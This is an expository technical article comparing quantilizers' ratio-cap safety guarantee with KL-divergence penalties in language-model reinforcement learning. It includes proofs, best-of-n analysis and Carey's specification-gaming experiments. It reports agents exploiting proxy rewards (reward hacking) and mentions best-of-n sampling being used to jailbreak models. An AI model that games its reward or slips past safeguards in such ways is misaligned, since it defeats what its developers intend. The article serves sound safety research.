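# Why a small KL divergence does not give the safety guarantee of a quantilizer

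## Quantilizers, KL divergence and the inference in question

A quantilizer is a proposed type of artificial agent that limits how hard it pursues its goal. A maximizer takes whichever available action scores highest. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers have some reason to trust, such as the actions a person would probably take in the same position. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from a top fraction set by the designers, such as the best tenth or hundredth. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, likens such an agent to a compromise between a human and a maximizer. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls it more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

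Quantilizers are of interest mainly because they limit expected harm, even when the score does not account for that harm and the designers do not know what it is. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of the trusted distribution causes, in expectation, at most ten times as much harm as the trusted distribution itself. If it samples from the best hundredth, the limit is 100 times as much.

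Developers of language models also start from a distribution they partly trust, the model before reinforcement learning (training by reward). Many of them measure how far training has moved the model from that starting point, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A small KL divergence does not show that the trained model has something like the quantilizer's guarantee. This is easy to miss because both the trained model and a quantilizer can be called "close" to the distribution they started from.

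### One decision, four actions

Taylor's example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its profit is the *proxy reward*, U, which the agent optimizes in place of what its operators want. The *true utility*, V, measures what they want, so it counts the crash as well as the profit. An action's *cost*, C, is the harm it does that U leaves out, and is never negative. The *error*, X = U − V, is the difference between the proxy reward and the true utility. In this example the error equals the cost, because U differs from V only in that it leaves out harm.

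In this example, an agent chooses among four plans, and the numbers are invented. The *base distribution*, γ, is the one we trust, and might be how often human traders choose each plan. A *policy*, π, is any other distribution over the same plans. The *density ratio*, π(a)/γ(a), is how many times as likely plan a is under the policy as under the base distribution.

| Plan | U | C | Base γ | Quantilizer | Its ratio | Lightly trained policy | Its ratio |
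|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Buy shares after research | 7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Buy shares with borrowed money | 9 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 4.74 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| Flood the market with orders and start a crash | 30 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The quantilizer in the table uses the fraction q = 0.1. It works down from the top of the ranking until it has collected 0.1 of the base's probability, taking all 0.01 from flooding the market and 0.09 of the 0.19 from borrowing. It then divides these amounts by 0.1 so that they add up to one. No plan can contribute more than its whole base probability, so no density ratio can exceed 1/q = 10. An upper limit on the density ratio that holds for every action is called a *ratio cap*.

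A maximizer would flood the market every time, at a cost of 100. The base distribution has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the quantilizer's is 0.10 × 100 = 10, exactly the tenfold increase that the guarantee permits. Even within that limit, the quantilizer's expected true utility is 1.1, against 5.61 for sampling from the base, because it raises the chance of a crash from 1 to 10 per cent. The guarantee is useful only where the base's expected cost is already small.

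KL divergence condenses all the ratios into a single figure. It is the average, under the policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/γ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions, and actions that the policy never takes add nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The figure is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For the lightly trained policy the four terms are 0.40 × log 0.80, 0.35 × log 1.17, 0.24 × log 1.26 and 0.01 × log 1, or about −0.089, 0.054, 0.056 and 0, which makes 0.021 nats. For the quantilizer the sum is 0.90 × log 4.74 + 0.10 × log 10, about 1.63 nats.

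The quantilizer's KL divergence is therefore nearly 80 times that of the lightly trained policy. The lightly trained policy also has modest ratios throughout, makes a crash no more likely than before, and leaves the expected cost unchanged. Cases like this make it appealing to infer safety from a small KL divergence. A ratio cap does limit the KL divergence. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a cap of 1/q keeps the KL divergence at or below log(1/q), which is 2.30 nats here. Arguing from a small KL divergence to a ratio cap requires the converse.

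### Why training penalizes KL divergence

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, but it is simplest to treat a whole response as one action. The base distribution is then the model before reinforcement learning, and the policy is the model during or after it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the policy towards responses that this reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy. The usual objective is therefore the expected proxy reward minus a penalty,

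E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖γ),

in which the weight β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure from the base.

There are two different reasons for the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, focus on one, preventing what they call distribution collapse. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β), an *exponentially tilted* version of the base, which keeps much of the original model's fluency and variety.

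The other reason is that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors (see the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model was trained and is presumably accurate. They also show that this protection can fail when the errors have extreme values. Developers often have both reasons in mind. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, lists language degradation, format drift and "exploitative outputs" as problems its penalty should prevent.

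Quantilizers and limits on KL divergence are both motivated by distrust of the reward, and both use an older distribution as an anchor.

Reported KL values may be per token or per response. *CatalyticMLLM* averages the log-ratio over the tokens of a response. Even an average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 400-token response, and the total matters because hidden cost usually depends on the response as a whole.

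### What current recipes do with the penalty

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is divided. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe KL penalties as widely used to stabilize training and preserve existing behaviour, but find little consensus among developers of the leading open models on core choices such as the objective. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers also use the penalty outside its original setting, to train reasoning models with a program that checks the answers instead of a reward model.

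Several prominent recipes for that setting have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. The French company Mistral gives much the same reason in *Magistral* (2025) and adds that computing the penalty requires keeping a copy of the reference model, which the company considers not worth the compute. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) reports more efficient training with the penalty's weight set to zero. Even if the penalty is seen as a safety device, dropping it here is less reckless than it may sound. *DAPO* scores answers by a fixed rule because learned reward models invite exploitation, and a rule that checks a sum leaves less room for exploitation, though still some.

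Others weaken the penalty or change the reference policy. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, lowers β from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80, and reports accuracy about two per cent better than with no penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty through long training runs but periodically resets the reference policy. Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for resets. If the penalty is towards a fixed base, it must be weak for the policy to come near the best achievable reward, and a weak penalty permits large deviations. In a case they construct, a standard training algorithm drives the probability of the best response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and a KL penalty towards the base does not prevent this.

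Resets also affect the safety argument, because after a reset the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy, which may already be far from the original base model. A small penalty then does not show that the policy is close to the original model, which is the one there was reason to trust.

Those who keep a penalty mostly give it a small weight. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value where a program checks the answers, and treats a weight of 1 as a stress test. A penalty does not always help. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a penalty on two domains of skill. A penalty of the kind defined above raised the average score from 39.0 to 47.8 in one comparison and lowered it from 52.6 to 30.5 in another.

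*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether a KL penalty prevents the exploitation of reward errors, and the result is discouraging. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model against a judge model of moderate quality, first with no penalty and then with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge not used in training found similar reward hacking at every weight. The test covers only one training judge and one base model, so it does not show that a penalty never helps. *ARMOR* (2026), which anchors the penalty to the best model so far, suggests a mechanism. A policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses without incurring a high penalty if the reference model already gives those responses some probability.

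Developers who drop the KL penalty can still measure the divergence, and claims that a policy stayed close to the reference tend to come from these measurements. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, shows KL divergence from the reference growing gradually as the smaller reasoning model trains. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a rise from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics, and a value of only 0.003 in a run on harder problems. The low value counts as a bad sign there because it means that training barely moved the policy. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) interprets its result more favourably. It reports a divergence below 0.3 over 150 steps with the penalty switched off, and concludes that the model had shifted "without catastrophic drift".

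### The inference in steps

That conclusion may well be right about a general deterioration of the model, which seems to be what *Leum-VL* means. The paper makes no claim about hidden costs, but a reader who knows about quantilizers could easily extend the reasoning as follows.

1. A quantilizer is safe because it stays close to its base distribution.
2. This policy has a small KL divergence from its base distribution.
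3. So this policy is close to its base distribution in the same sense as a quantilizer.
4. So it optimizes mildly, and its expected hidden cost is at most a modest multiple of the base's.

*Mild optimization* is pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes, which here means selecting only weakly among the actions of the base distribution.

Step 1 is true if "close" means a ratio cap and the base's expected cost is small. Step 2 is a measurement, which can be accurate if the reference is the trusted base and the figure covers whole responses. Step 4 would follow from step 3 under the same assumption about the base's cost. The error is in step 3, because a small KL divergence doesn't limit each action the way a quantilizer does. A quantilizer makes no action, however rare, more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. KL divergence is an average, which can stay small while one very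 rare action becomes hundreds of times likelier. If most of the hidden cost comes from that action, as it does for the trader who can crash the market, the expected cost grows by nearly the same factor.

Kwa and colleagues point to experiments in which performance on the true goal begins to fall once the KL divergence grows too large, so keeping it low is sensible practice even without a theorem to justify it. But those experiments measured average performance with particular reward models, so they don't establish the quantilizer's guarantee, which covers every cost function, including costs that nobody thought to measure.

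## Why the quantilizer's bound requires a cap on the density ratio

The quantilizer's guarantee can cover costs that nobody thought to measure because its proof uses only one fact about cost, which is that it is never negative. A policy's expected cost is the sum of π(a) · C(a) over all actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by γ(a) turns that sum into an average under the base distribution:

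E_π[C] = Σ γ(a) · (π(a)/γ(a)) · C(a) ≤ M · Σ γ(a) · C(a) = M · E_γ[C].

Here M is the policy's largest density ratio. No term in the sum is negative, so replacing every smaller ratio with M cannot lower the sum. A quantilizer's largest ratio is at most 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose the base distribution chooses each of ten actions with probability 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks at random between the two top-scoring actions, which raises the probability of each to 0.5, a ratio of 5. If one of these two does 10 units of harm and the other nine actions do none, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 under the base distribution and 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the quantilizer, exactly 1/q times as much. The quantilizer reaches the limit because all of the harm comes from an action with the largest ratio. Its expected harm would equal the base distribution's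 if every action did 1 unit of harm, and would be zero if the only harmful action ranked third or lower.

Rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution by filtering draws from another, makes a ratio cap more concrete. To sample from π, the procedure draws an action from γ and keeps it with probability π(a)/(M · γ(a)); otherwise it discards the action and draws again. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, this works only if no density ratio exceeds M. Producing one action takes M draws on average. The kept action is one of those draws, so its expected cost cannot exceed the expected total cost of all of them, which is M times the expected cost of a single draw from γ. A policy with a ratio cap of 100 is therefore no worse, in expectation, than 100 actions from the base distribution taken together.

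The cap applies to classes of actions as well as single ones. MIRI uses this to answer the old objection that an agent that settles for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. If the base distribution delegates to a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

### The converse

The proof shows that a cap on the density ratio is sufficient for the guarantee, and the cap is also necessary. Suppose the expected cost of a policy π is at most K times that of the base γ for every cost function. Choose any action a* and set its cost to 1/γ(a*), with zero cost for every other action. The base's expected cost is then γ(a*) · 1/γ(a*) = 1, and the policy's is π(a*)/γ(a*), so this ratio must be at most K. Because a* could be any action, every density ratio must be at most K.

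A cost guarantee with factor K that holds for every non-negative cost function is therefore the same thing as a ratio cap of K. The logarithm of the largest density ratio is the *max-divergence*,

D_∞(π‖γ) = max log( π(a)/γ(a) ),

where the maximum runs over all the actions that the policy may take. The guarantee holds with factor K exactly when the max-divergence is at most log K. Max-divergence and KL divergence summarize the same list of log-ratios, but max-divergence takes the largest and KL takes the policy's average. Any other measure of distance supports the guarantee only to the extent that it limits the largest ratio.

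The adversary represents the designers' ignorance. If they do not know which actions are harmful, they cannot rule out that the harm lies in the actions whose probability the policy has increased most. This may be close to what happens in practice. The trader's plan to crash the market scores highest because the proxy reward does not count the crash, so selecting for profit also selects for harm that the reward omits. But the argument also lets the adversary assign enormous harm to a very rare action. If designers had reason to think that no single action could be that harmful, they could use a weaker condition than a cap on the ratio.

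### Why the top fraction is the best choice under a cap

Many policies, including the base distribution, keep the density ratio at or below 1/q. Taylor proved that none of them has a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer, and an exchange argument shows why.

A policy that obeys the cap gives each action a at most probability γ(a)/q. If the highest-scoring action below its limit scores higher than the lowest-scoring action with nonzero probability, we can move probability from the second to the first until the first reaches its limit or the second has none left. The new policy still obeys the cap, and its expected proxy reward is higher by the amount of probability moved times the difference in score. Repeating this until no such pair remains gives the quantilizer, in which the best actions are at their limits, the worst have zero probability, and at most one action in between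 is partly filled.

In the example with ten actions, suppose the scores run from 1 to 10 and a policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the top three. Its expected score is 9.2. The cap allows each action up to 0.5, so the third action's probability can move to the first two, 0.1 to each. This raises the expected score to 9.5, but it also raises the worst-case cost from four times the base's to five times, the most the cap allows.

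Combined with the converse above, this means that for whatever multiple of the base's cost the designers will accept, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy that can guarantee that multiple for all costs. A comment under *Explained simply*, an introductory post on quantilizers, argues that this theorem was the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general idea of keeping a policy near a safe one, which RLHF already contains as the KL penalty. The same comment points out that reinforcement learning with a KL constraint has its own optimality property. An exponentially tilted policy earns the most reward for a given KL divergence, as a quantilizer does for a given max-divergence, but only a limit on max-divergence is equivalent to the cost guarantee.

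Under the theorem's assumptions, a quantilizer would gain nothing by discarding the top of the ranking, even though the proxy is most likely to be wrong there. One reader of *Explained simply* suggests doing this by sampling from between the 85th and 95th percentiles. In the example, choosing between the second- and third-ranked actions raises two probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, just as choosing between the top two does, so the worst-case harm is the same and the expected score falls from 9.5 to 8.5. Cutting off the top makes sense only if the designers know something about where the errors lie. According to a reply in the LessWrong thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, discarding the top can be best if the proxy gets worse fast enough towards the extreme, but ordinary quantilizers keep it because the distance measure derived in the proof ignores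 this. The standard design is right for designers who know nothing about the errors, but most designers know something about them.

Another objection is that the guarantee weakens as fast as the selection strengthens. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers from models trained on human behaviour, argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it takes a lot of computation for what it adds. The arithmetic supports the second claim, since finding an action in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws from the base distribution and results in a ratio cap of 1,000. A commenter replies that, if the base distribution is safe and the task needs only weak selection, a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than an agent built without such a model, not safer than the model itself.

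### When the proxy can also understate utility

Taylor's bound assumes that the proxy can only overstate true utility. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Carey calls the part of true utility that the proxy leaves out the implicit reward. It equals V − U, the negative of the error X, so it is negative for hidden harms and positive for hidden benefits. Carey assumes that the base's expected implicit reward is at least −k, meaning that the demonstrators did not do much hidden harm on average.

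Suppose first that no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, while hidden harms may be of any size. The quantilizer Q then has the guarantee

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

This follows from the one-line proof with c − (V − U) as the cost, since that quantity is never negative. Its average under the base is at most c + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q, and rearranging gives the formula. When c = 0, the formula reduces to Taylor's bound. When q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guaranteed utility by 9, because the base's hidden benefits may have offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer can drop the actions with the benefits while making the harmful ones ten times as likely.

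The proof requires a lower limit on the hidden cost of each action. It requires no upper limit, so a single action may be catastrophically costly, provided that the base takes it rarely enough for the base's expected cost to stay small. People sometimes reverse this condition, as in a comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* which states that the guarantee depends on an upper limit.

If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Any policy that differs from the base makes at least one action more likely and at least one less likely. The adversary can assign a huge harm to the first and a huge benefit to the second, sized to cancel under the base. In the example with ten actions, suppose the top action has a hidden harm of 10,000 units and the bottom one a hidden benefit of 10,000. The base's average is then zero, and the quantilizer's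 is −5,000. Multiplying both figures by a thousand makes the quantilizer's average a thousand times worse and leaves the base's at zero. Carey concludes that the base distribution is the only policy with any guarantee in this setting. MIRI's announcement lists a closely related limitation, which is that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

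Carey also considers the case where hidden harm cannot exceed c but hidden benefits can be any size. Always taking the top-scoring action then guarantees at least the maximum of U minus c, and imitating the base guarantees at least the base's average of U minus k. Carey's theorem states that every policy's guarantee is below both figures, which cannot be right, because the better of these two policies reaches the larger figure. The proof does show that no policy can guarantee more than the larger figure, which is enough for Carey's conclusion that an intermediate quantilizer has no advantage in this case.

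In all of these cases, if a policy gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base, the base's expected cost contains no information about that action, and the policy's expected cost can be anything. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. Where actions vary continuously, as with the force on a motor, each exact action has zero probability under the base. A method that settles on the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations therefore has no guarantee, however much weight it gives to resemblance. The KL divergence is infinite in such cases, so measuring it would reveal this failure.

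### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. For each, the agent learned from a proxy reward that differed from the true one.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley to a finish line) | How far right the car is at each step | A penalty for every step taken | 901 |
| Hopper (make a one-legged robot move forward) | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | 3,835 |
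| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | The game's score | The score, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy directly. The description of the methods gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

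The reinforcement learning agents all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents on all three tasks.

The results were mixed when compared with plain imitation. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did not. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favorable than the paper's results section.

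Video Pinball is the only one of the three where Taylor's assumption holds, since the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. Quantilization did best on Hopper, where the theory gives no guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits harm but doesn't guarantee better performance than imitation. Carey suggests that practice may depart from the theory because the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full base distribution, and because the networks only approximated what they were imitating. The samples were also small (a hundredth of 380 games is about four). A network trained on four games may make mistakes that no human player would make, and nothing in this kind of training caps the density ratio. The experiments date from 2019 and used small networks on simple games, so they are weak evidence about quantilizing a modern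 language model.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* is the closest method to a quantilizer in common use. It draws n responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

Best-of-n obeys a ratio cap of n. It can return a particular response only if that response is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times the base's, for every non-negative cost function. The exact probabilities, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive for a finite set of responses with distinct scores, show where the ratio comes close to n. Let F(a) be the probability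 that one draw from the base scores no higher than response a, and let F⁻(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

The difference F(a) − F⁻(a) is γ(a). Factoring it out leaves the ratio of the new probability to the base probability, as a sum of n terms that are each at most 1. The ratio is therefore at most n, and it comes close to n only for a rare response at the very top. If the best response has a base probability of 0.001, best-of-100 returns it 9.5 per cent of the time, which is about 95 times as often. A response near the median becomes far less likely than it was under the base distribution.

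A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n, so by Taylor's theorem its expected reward is at least as high. The difference is small. If the score is a response's percentile under the base, best-of-100 averages about 99.0 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 99.5. This agrees with the comment under *Explained simply*, which recommends best-of-n because it is simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

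A developer can also draw N responses and choose at random among the best m. Each drawn copy of a response has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen, and the expected number of copies is N times the response's base probability, so the density ratio is at most N/m. Choosing among the best 10 of 1,000 draws caps the ratio at 100, the same as best-of-100. The developer can enforce this cap without knowing the exact probability of any response or where the top hundredth begins.

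This assumes that each draw is a complete action. If the agent selects again at every step of a long task, the cap for the whole task may be much larger. A cap also gives little protection if the base distribution is harmful. Beirami and colleagues mention that others have used best-of-n for jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce output that its developers tried to prevent. If a forbidden response has a base probability of one in 10,000, then 10,000 draws will include it about 63 per cent of the time, and best-of-n will select it if the score favours it. The density ratio is still capped at 10,000, but that cap is too loose to be useful.

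### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n and quantilizers show how the ratio cap relates to the KL divergence, because both have a known cap and a KL divergence that is easy to calculate. If the top fraction has a base probability of exactly q, every action the quantilizer takes has a density ratio of 1/q. The average log-ratio then equals the largest, so the KL divergence and the max-divergence are both log(1/q). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the general rule that sampling from a subset of the base has a KL divergence equal to minus the log of the subset's probability.

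For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each response with its percentile u under the base, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the base distribution of u is uniform. The largest of n such values has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio. The log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u, and the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives the formula. The first term, log n, is the max-divergence. KL divergence is smaller by the second term, (n − 1)/n, because it averages the log-ratio, and best-of-n often returns a response a little below the top, where the ratio is smaller than n.

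*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the formula in 2020 without deriving it, and reported KL divergences from 1.2 nats for best-of-8 to 5.2 nats for best-of-512. OpenAI's post presents the formula as exact for a base distribution without point masses, meaning that no single response has a positive probability. Language models do give single responses positive probability, but much of the later literature still used the formula as an equality.

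Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. At n = 100 the formula gives more than five times the actual KL divergence. The largest density ratio also stays below 2 for every n, because an output with a base probability of one half can become at most twice as likely.

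The correction matters less for long responses, because each one is usually very unlikely. If no response has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ of one in a million, this bound is about 0.02 nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a different proof, which extends the upper limit to infinite sets of responses and, under a further assumption, to rewards that give several responses the same score. The formula is exact when each response has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution under the base. Mroueh also derives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family with an order α that runs from KL divergence at α = 1 to max-divergence as α goes to infinity, and that gives more weight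 to large ratios as α grows. The limit for best-of-n is

log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ) / (α − 1).

For n = 100, this is 3.6 nats at order 1, 3.9 at order 2, and 4.6 as the order goes to infinity. The last figure is log 100, the logarithm of the ratio cap n.

Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore have different caps. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats and a ratio cap of 100, while a quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a cap of about 37. For large n, the cap of best-of-n is about 2.7 times that of a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. That difference is tolerable, and a developer could safely convert a KL divergence into a cap for these two methods, but only because each method fixes the shape of the distribution of ratios.

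OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. Best-of-60,000 makes no response more than 60,000 times as likely as it was under the base. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a KL divergence of 10 nats does not imply that limit or any other that holds for every response, because the training does not fix how the density ratio varies across responses.

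## How a small KL divergence allows a large ratio on a rare action

A policy can have a tiny KL divergence and an enormous density ratio if the ratio is large only on one rare event. Suppose a disastrous event has probability b under the base distribution. A policy raises that probability to p and scales every other action down by the same factor, (1 − p)/(1 − b). Only two density ratios then occur, so

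KL = p · log(p/b) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

Let b be one in a billion and p one in a thousand, so that the policy makes the disaster a million times as likely. The first term is 0.001 × log 1,000,000, or 0.0138, and the second is −0.0010, so the KL divergence is 0.0128 nats. This is smaller than the 0.021 nats of the lightly trained policy in the stock-market example, which left the chance of a crash unchanged.

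If the event costs a billion units and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost is 1 under the base and 1,000,000 under the policy. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence, 0.0128 nats, has q = e^(−0.0128), or about 0.987. It discards the worst 1.3 per cent of the base distribution, so its ratio cap is 1.013 and its expected cost cannot exceed 1.013. Applying that bound to the policy would underestimate its expected cost by a factor of nearly a million.

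This policy can be optimal under the usual training objective, whose optimum multiplies each action's original probability by exp(U/β) and renormalizes. If the proxy reward U gives every ordinary action the same score and the disaster a score 13.8β higher, the disaster's probability rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. At β = 0.04, a common KL weight when a program checks the answers, that difference in proxy reward is only 0.55.

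Training may never reach that optimum. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using responses the policy has produced, and a million draws from the base have only about one chance in a thousand of including a one-in-a-billion event. An isolated event this rare will often stay rare because training never samples it. This protection comes from limited sampling and would exist without a KL penalty. It is weaker if the disaster resembles common responses that training rewards, or if the policy can reach it through many small changes that training samples often.

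### Why the large ratio adds so little

KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability for the action. The disaster's ratio is a million, but its logarithm is only 13.8, and that log-ratio gets a weight of one thousandth in the average. If b were one in a trillion and p still one in a thousand, the ratio would be a thousand times larger, but the KL divergence would rise only from 0.0128 to 0.0197 nats.

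Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain KL divergence in terms of an observer who sees the policy's actions and tries to tell whether the policy or the base produced them. The KL divergence is the average evidence each action gives that the policy produced it. In the example, each ordinary action is very slight evidence for the base (0.001 nats), while the disaster would be strong evidence for the policy (13.8 nats). Over 100 decisions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the disaster doesn't occur and the observer sees nothing suspicious. A small KL divergence means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart from a few samples, but they can still differ greatly in how often they cause something rare.

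Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence even less sensitive to the disaster. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, limits KL(γ‖π), which averages under the old policy instead of the new one. The disaster's log-ratio then has a weight of one in a billion, and the divergence in the example falls to 0.0010 nats. Nearly all of that comes from the slight reduction in the other actions' probabilities, so it would be about the same however rare the disaster was under the old policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains that this direction penalizes a policy for dropping actions that the old policy took.

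Russo contrasts such limits with one on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution. This divergence heavily penalizes a policy for giving much probability to actions that were very rare. In the example it is about 1,000, because squaring the ratio of a million and multiplying by the base probability of one in a billion gives 1,000.

### How probable a rare event can become

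A limit on KL divergence does restrict the probability of rare events to some extent. Cohen and colleagues write that it ensures very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". Whether this is reassuring depends on how unlikely those outcomes remain, which we can calculate with the two-outcome formula.

Actions fall into two groups, those that cause the event and those that do not. The KL divergence of the whole policy equals the two-outcome KL divergence plus a weighted average of the divergences within the two groups. Divergences are never negative, so every policy that gives the event probability p has at least the KL divergence in the formula. Scaling the probabilities of all the other actions by one factor, as the example does, makes the event more likely with the smallest possible KL divergence.

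The formula can be rearranged as

KL = p · log(1/b) + (1 − p) · log(1/(1 − b)) − H(p),

where H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative, and H(p) is never more than log 2, its value for a fair coin. Dropping the first and replacing the second by its maximum leaves p · log(1/b) − log 2 ≤ KL, and so

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/b).

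The approximate KL ceiling depends on the base probability b only through a logarithm, while a quantilizer's ceiling, b/q, is proportional to b. When the quantilizer's top fraction has a base probability of exactly q, b/q equals b · e^KL. The table compares these two ceilings and adds the exact KL ceiling, found by solving the two-outcome formula for p numerically.

| KL (nats) | Base probability b | Simple ceiling, (KL + log 2)/log(1/b) | Exact ceiling under KL | Quantilizer's ceiling, b/q |
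|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.051 | 0.0016 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.034 | 0.00079 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 0.025 | 0.00052 | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.123 | 0.095 | 2.72 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.082 | 0.059 | 2.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.061 | 0.043 | 2.72 × 10⁻¹² |

When an event becomes a million times rarer under the base, the quantilizer's ceiling on its probability also falls by a factor of a million. The exact KL ceiling falls by a factor of only about three at 0.01 nats and about two at 1 nat. With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a policy could cause an event more than 4 per cent of the time even if its probability under the base is one in a trillion.

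At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the simple ceiling is 30 to 50 times too high, because its allowance of log 2 (0.69 nats) is much larger than the divergence itself. At 1 nat, it is less than 50% too high. For small KL divergences, it is better to solve the two-outcome formula or use the approximation KL ≈ p · log(p/b), which Kwa and colleagues give for cases where p is small but much larger than b.

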